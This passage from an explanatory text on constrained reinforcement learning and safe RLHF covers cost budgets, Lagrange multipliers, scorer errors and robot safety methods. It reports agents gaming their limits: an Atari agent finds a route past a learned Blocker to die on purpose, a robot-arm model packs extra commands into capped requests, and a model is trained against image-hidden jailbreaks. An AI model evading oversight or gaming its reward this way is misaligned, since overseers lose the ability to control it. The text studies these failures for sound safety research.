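in every run, not just on average. With K = 0, every point on the sensor would represent a patch in the bin. But nobody has trained an agent this way in the grid, and it may be harder than it sounds. The designer could simply disable the rug, but she would also have to stop the robot from picking up dirt that it can't deliver in time.

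The comparison between the agents has other weaknesses. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. The penalised agent also learned from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch.

The sensor-only agent probably had no demonstrations, though this isn't certain. Osei describes them only as part of the remedy, but lists them in a table of settings that is meant to cover both agents "except where noted", and notes no exception. The table also gives the penalty weight as 2 without noting an exception, although the sensor-only agent had a weight of 0. So the table probably describes the penalised agent.

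This matters because the demonstrations contributed to the result. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and its true performance fell back towards the sensor-only agent's, despite the penalty. Probably the penalty makes delivery the better policy and the demonstrations help the agent discover it. Covering dirt takes one action, but delivery takes a long sequence that random exploration seldom finds. To separate the two effects, Osei would have to train one agent with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations, for the same length of time.

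Finally, both agents trained and ran on a single layout, so the result shows that a well-chosen cost can remove a known exploit in that layout, but not how often it would do so in other rooms.

### Agents that got round a limit

In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent found an exploit that its designers had missed. The researchers wanted agents to learn Atari games without ever causing outcomes they labelled catastrophes. A person watched the agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked dangerous actions. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over the blocking.

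In *Road Runner*, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent had a strong incentive to do this, because dying at the right moment made it repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, and for a long time the death rate stayed very low. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise the danger in that position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

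The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action, but this didn't help, because the same network triggered both the block and the penalty. The Blocker would have seemed to work if someone had inspected it after 10 million frames.

A limit can also fail because it applies to the wrong unit. *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to control a robot arm by writing code. The model could make at most 60 requests per episode, but this cap did not limit how many movement commands it put in each request. During reinforcement learning, the average request in a failed episode went from 0.78 movement commands to 1.39. In episodes where the robot succeeded, the average went from 0.69 to 1.05.

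This is a mild case. Fan and colleagues don't report any damage from the extra movements, and packing more work into a request may sometimes be sensible. Their system also caps physical actions at 120 per episode during training, but at 1.39 movement commands per request, even an episode with all 60 requests would contain only about 83, so that cap would seldom have mattered. Fan and colleagues dealt with the increase by adding a small penalty for each physical action beyond one and a half times the usual number for the task.

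### Repairing a faulty cost measure

One remedy is to measure the same harm in several ways. A stock count at the end of each shift would record six missing plates after a shift in the back aisle, and a budget of 2 on that count would rule the plan out. The owner should set a separate budget for each measure instead of limiting their average. Otherwise a plan with a camera count of 0 and four missing plates would average 2 and still pass.

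The measures have to fail for different reasons. If a camera and a stock count each miss 10% of breakages independently, only 1% of breakages escape both. Two cameras on the same wall share a blind spot, so the second adds very little. Even with independent errors, an optimising agent may find plans that cause breakages both the camera and the stock count miss. The stock count, for example, doesn't detect damage to plates that are chipped but still on the shelf. Extra measures make such plans rarer and harder to find, but each also brings false alarms that can rule out good plans.

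A safety margin is easier to add. If the owner knows that the camera records at least half of all breakages, she can halve the budget from 2 to 1, and the true average will be at most 2. This works only if she knows how large the error can be. The plan in the back aisle has a count of 1, so it passes even with the lower budget. To exclude it, she would have to set the budget below 1, which would leave only the slow plan, with its 40 crates. If the count in the back aisle were 0, no margin would exclude it.

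Wu and colleagues use pessimistic cost estimates, as LAMBDA does, but take them from several cost critics instead of several world models:

upper estimate = mean + k × standard deviation

where k sets the degree of caution. If five critics predict costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.1. With a budget of 5, the mean would pass, but the upper estimate is about 5.05 at k = 0.5 and 8.2 at k = 2. In their experiments, this reduced violations but could also lower the reward, because it excluded some policies that were in fact safe. They therefore add an augmented Lagrangian, which keeps training close to one good policy. The agent then collects more data around that policy, the critics come to agree, and the margin shrinks.

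Other methods also err on the side of caution. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. For agents that learn only from recorded data, *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses an upper estimate like that of Wu and colleagues, even though this narrows the choice of policies. Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states the agent recently visited and add an extra cost in similar states. They raise its weight when the critic's estimates are too low and reduce it when they are too high. In their tests, this greatly reduced violations while keeping reward about the same.

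These methods can correct errors in predicting the recorded cost, but not errors in the record itself. Wu and colleagues train all their critics on the same data, so the critics can all be wrong about the back aisle, just as models trained only on dry floors can all be wrong about wet ones. Gao and colleagues store only states with a positive recorded cost, so an accident that the camera missed never enters the memory. Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. The framework in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) guarantees with high probability that a trained model meets its constraint, but that constraint applies to the measured cost.

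Someone has to compare the record with the world to find its errors. *Trial without Error* searched the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels after the failure in *Road Runner*, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the network. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

The earlier example of 902 allowed plans suggests that an audit should concentrate on the policy that training selected, especially if its reward is surprisingly high for its recorded cost, because an under-measured harm is most likely there. The audit should also use a measure that was not used in training. If the owner adds the stock count to the robot's constraints, the count is no longer an independent check, and the next audit needs a different measure, such as an inspection for chipped plates.

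Audits take longer as an agent improves, because its failures become rarer. In *Pong*, an untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so a person could collect 120 examples in about four hours. After the agent learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. Nobody knows how many rounds of correction a system will need, since each round removes only the exploits that someone has found. If Marklund and colleagues are right that a very capable agent has too many possible failures to list, more rounds may always be needed.

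A constraint makes an audit easier to interpret, which is part of the accountability that Ramirez and colleagues want from stated limits. If the owner has promised at most two broken plates per shift and the stock count finds six, the constraint has failed, whatever the camera recorded. If she had set only a penalty weight of 10, she could still count the broken plates, but she would have no stated limit to compare the count with. The constraint helps in this way only if she writes the limit in terms of broken plates and treats the camera as one way of checking it. A limit of "two breakages on camera" would still be met if the camera had recorded only two of the six.

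## Constraints in training language models and robot models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give answers that people prefer. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The language model then trains with those scores as its reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Researchers measure this drift by KL divergence.

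The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers score R₁ and R₂, the estimated probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

so a lead of one point means a probability of 73%.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

A single preference between two answers has to cover everything people want from them. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al.) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer would be more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. To choose between them, an annotator must weigh helpfulness against harm, and another annotator may weigh them differently.

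Dai and colleagues therefore had 70 annotators judge the two qualities separately. The annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

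A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safe and unsafe marks. The marks are necessary because rankings only show which answer is worse. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the rankings the same but could change whether the average is within a budget. The marks fix the zero point, so harmful answers should have positive costs and safe answers negative ones.

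Training then uses a Lagrange multiplier, with an update that multiplies λ instead of adding to it:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − budget)

where α is the learning rate. With this form, λ can never become negative.

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, using the same kind of reward and cost scores. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the starting model. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the model less than the multiplier did. A weight between those values might have come closer, since the tested weights were widely spaced.

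The full procedure had three rounds and started from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. According to the annotators, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer the new model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

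The constraint was only partly responsible for this improvement. In each round, the researchers also collected new comparisons, and from the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately helped too. A model trained on single overall preferences instead became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with the full method.

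*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images, with separate annotations for helpfulness and safety and the same multiplier update. Other successors change the limit or how it is enforced. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

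### Stopping before the reward goes wrong

A constraint can also protect people from flaws in the reward. A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when training pushes its score too high. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second one on its labels. Training for a higher score from the second model initially raised the score from the first as well, but training too far could lower it. With real users, the result might be a model that gives long-winded answers or invents facts to sound like an expert.

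In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) try to raise each part of the reward only to its "proxy point", the level where it stops being a good guide. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One part of its reward, METEOR, measured how closely the words matched what a person had said next. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as informing or asking. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they used an average of other measures of text quality and variety instead.

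To find the proxy points, the researchers first trained models to maximise each score alone, without the penalty for drift, and plotted the quality measure against that score. Quality rose to a peak and then fell. But the two scores are correlated, so raising one also changes the other. The researchers therefore used the results of all these runs to fit a surface giving quality as a function of both scores, and took the scores at its highest point as the targets. These targets differed from the two separate peaks and gave better results in later training.

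The most successful version reverses the usual arrangement by rewarding the model for staying close to the original model and using constraints to require both scores to equal their targets. If a score is above its target, its multiplier falls and eventually becomes negative, which penalizes the score and pushes it back down.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLHF using fixed weights. They chose the best weights from ten initial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points, so neither method had more tuning. The constrained version reached higher quality, and when they trained both for three times as long, it was also more stable. A version that required the scores only to reach their targets did nearly as well. A third version, which maximised a weighted sum of the scores while keeping each at or below its target, did worse, probably because its training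 was unstable.

The targets have to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% lower, quality rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With targets 10% higher, training ignored the pull towards the original model and pushed the scores past the point where they were useful.

Finding the two targets with ten runs of 128,000 steps takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried searching for them within a single run of 256,000 steps. The search repeatedly trains the model to meet a pair of targets, measures the resulting quality, and uses that to choose the next pair. This gave strong results with much less computation, although one search ended at a pair that was better than nearby pairs but not the best overall. The researchers also caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good pair.

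All these methods need some access to the true measure of quality. If that measure is human judgement, people have to rate answers during training or in earlier runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, and it also finds the proxy point by comparison with a "gold" model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends also checking the final system with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts, because a high reward score isn't enough.

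### When the multiplier cancels out

Much recent training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm rates each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. This method needs no critic, but it can cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier.

Han (2026) gives a simple case in *Safety as a Budget*, where p is a scorer's probability that an answer to a harmful prompt gives real help with the request. The reward is 1 − p, and the constraint subtracts λp, for a total of 1 − (1 + λ)p. If two answers have p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, their totals are 0.9 and 0.7 without a multiplier, and 0.5 and −0.5 with λ = 4. The multiplier makes both the gap and the standard deviation five times as large, so the ratings are +1 and −1 either way. In Han's experiments, the multiplier rose above 3 without making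 the model any safer.

Girgis and colleagues, in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by rescaling the reward and each cost separately, as in their lava experiment. They also tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from camera images. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The overall score in the table is zero for any scene in which the car breaks one of these rules or runs a red light.

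| Training | No at-fault collision | Within the drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Informed fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

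Training with either set of fixed weights made the car drive faster and less carefully, and lowered its overall score. The researchers chose the informed set based on the starting model's behaviour and put 80% of the weight on staying within the drivable area. They tried only these two sets, so a longer search might have found a better one.

The constraints helped, but the car still didn't meet them. It left the drivable area in about one scene in 14, although the limit was one in 100. All the trained models did worse on a second group of artificial scenes, which test whether the car can recover from a bad position. Constrained GRPO scored 0.516 there, slightly below PPO with multipliers (0.536) and well above the informed weights (0.385).

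The researchers also trained a model directly on the overall score, which drops to zero if an answer breaks any rule. That model reached only 0.612 on the ordinary scenes. When every answer in a group breaks a rule, they all score zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish minor violations from severe ones.

In a third experiment, Girgis and colleagues rewarded language models for short solutions to school maths problems and treated the correctness and format of the answer as constraints. They compared this with GDPO, a method that weights the same aims without multipliers. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 88.7% of the problems under the constraints and 76.8% with GDPO. Training with GDPO made its solutions about half as long, at 127 tokens against 257, but sacrificed correct answers to do so.

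### A scorer with the wrong average

Han trained a small model that reads images and text, with the constraints that it could help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, unlike a sum, which a program can check, so another language model scored each answer.

That scorer was fairly good at telling which of two answers was worse, but it greatly overestimated how often the model refused. It put the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when the real rate was 2%. If a scorer's average is too high by b, a multiplier that settles down holds the true rate at

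true rate = budget − b

With a budget of 10% and an error of 16 percentage points, the target is −6%, which no model can reach. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising, even though the model refused hardly any harmless requests. This pressure against refusing also made it harder to stay within the budget for harm. An error in the other direction can switch a constraint off, as in the cluttered room when the sensor recorded only 40% of the bumps.

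Han corrects this with a table that converts the scorer's probabilities into rates. The table is fitted to labelled answers from training prompts, and about 200 labels for each question were enough to reduce the error to about one percentage point. The results below are averages over three runs. The last column comes from only 100 requests. On a larger set of 400, the model with the corrected scorer refused at most 2%.

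| Training | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets with the original scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets with the corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Correcting the scorer therefore mattered more than adding the budgets. In a different version of the training, Han tried a fixed multiplier of 2 for harm. That model helped with 9.7% of harmful requests, while a model with an automatically adjusted multiplier, which ended at about 2.1, helped with 7.1%. With one run of each, this is only weak evidence that adjusting the multiplier works better than fixing it.

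The labels came from a larger language model that also judged the final results, so the correction might have taught the model to score well with that judge. Han checked for this and found that a correction based on another model's labels worked almost as well, and that a human annotator mostly agreed with the judge.

When training limited harmful help to 20%, 10% and 5% of requests, the model gave harmful help on 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% of new requests, respectively. Tighter limits made the model safer, but it exceeded the 5% limit on requests outside the training prompts.

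### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (2025) applied the constrained Markov decision process to these models, with a limit on expected total cost. Later work has mostly questioned that limit. *ShieldVLA* (2026) objects that Lagrangian training on an average cost often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It learns a reachability function from camera images instead. Training maximises the reward where this function indicates that the robot is safe, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. Across five sets of navigation and handling tasks, this method reduced the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

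*VLSA* (2025) objects instead that, however a robot was trained, its behaviour still depends on the model's probabilities, with nothing to enforce a physical boundary while it moves. VLSA therefore adds a safety layer at run time, which requires no further training. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constraint in training but takes the costs from a video world model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each action.

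These studies compare ways of limiting harm with each other, so they give little evidence about whether a limit works better than a well-chosen penalty. They also rely on learned judgements of safety. ShieldVLA replaces hand-labelled costs with scores from a vision-language model that follows a written rubric, and that model can be wrong in the same way as Han's scorer.

### Weighted rewards in common use

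Girgis and colleagues write that large models are commonly trained with reward weights that someone sets by hand and keeps fixed. They mention Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on a model's own feedback based on written principles, as a case where helpfulness and harmlessness are typically combined into one reward. *Safe RLHF* cites Meta's Llama 2 as an example of weights that need manual adjustment. These are outsiders' descriptions of methods from 2022 and 2023, and they may not match how developers train their current models.

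Ordinary RLHF may already contain one constraint, a limit on how far the model drifts from the original. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the weight on the drift penalty often rises when the model has drifted too far and falls when it hasn't, as a Lagrange multiplier does. But a model can do harm without drifting far.

### What carries over from control problems

The mathematics of budgets and multipliers applies to language models as well as robots. The main difference is how the cost is measured. A robot's broken vases are easy to count, whereas the cost of a language model's answer is estimated by another model. In the last two rounds of *Safe RLHF*, this cost model misclassified the safety of about 15% of the answers in its test data. The final language model gave harmful answers to 2.45% of prompts, so the cost model's error rate was several times the rate of harm it was meant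 to detect. The two figures come from different sets of answers, but they suggest that a much stricter limit would be hard to enforce with that cost model.

A learned cost can also make the budget hard to interpret. *Safe RLHF* set its budget at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Readers can't tell how much harm a budget of −3 allows, as they could with "one broken vase in a thousand runs". Han's 10% is much clearer, if someone has checked the scorer's average.

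Limiting only the average rate of harm is also riskier when a model answers this many prompts. At a rate of 2.45%, a million such prompts would produce 24,500 harmful answers. Ramirez and colleagues warn that under a fixed penalty, a language model that should never give unsafe answers may give a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness. A limit on the average allows the same trade, since the model can give some unsafe answers and still stay within it.

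The average also depends on who is asking, so a language model can exceed its budget when its users change, like the cleaning robot sent to a street full of vases. Some users also search for prompts that get harmful help. On HADES, a set of attacks that hide the harmful request in optimised images, Han's model with the corrected scorer still helped 12.8% of the time. This was far below the 28.9% under standard GRPO, but above the 10% budget and well above the 4.8% on the other test prompts.

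Shields and reachability filters predict where each action leads, so they don't have to rely on averages. The prediction is a short formula for a braking robot, but for an answer about chemistry it would have to cover what the reader knows, wants and does next. A developer can still have a second model check each answer before the user sees it, and Dai and colleagues recommend checking a model's inputs and outputs in addition to training it. Such a filter works at run time, as a shield does, but it can't offer a shield's guarantee without a reliable model of the consequences.

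Language models do make it easier to specify a constraint, because it can be written in ordinary words. Han's scorer checks whether a response gives substantive, usable help with a harmful request, so nobody had to list the dangerous recipes or find a physical quantity that they share. This could help with the passport and the leaflet too, since a model trained on text about passports can tell which one people want to keep.

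A constraint still covers only the harms that someone thought to ask about. The 14 categories of harm in *Safe RLHF* include animal abuse and terrorism, but none covers an answer that carelessly tells a user to run a command that deletes all her files. Annotators could mark that answer as safe, and if they didn't notice the mistake, they might even rank it as helpful.
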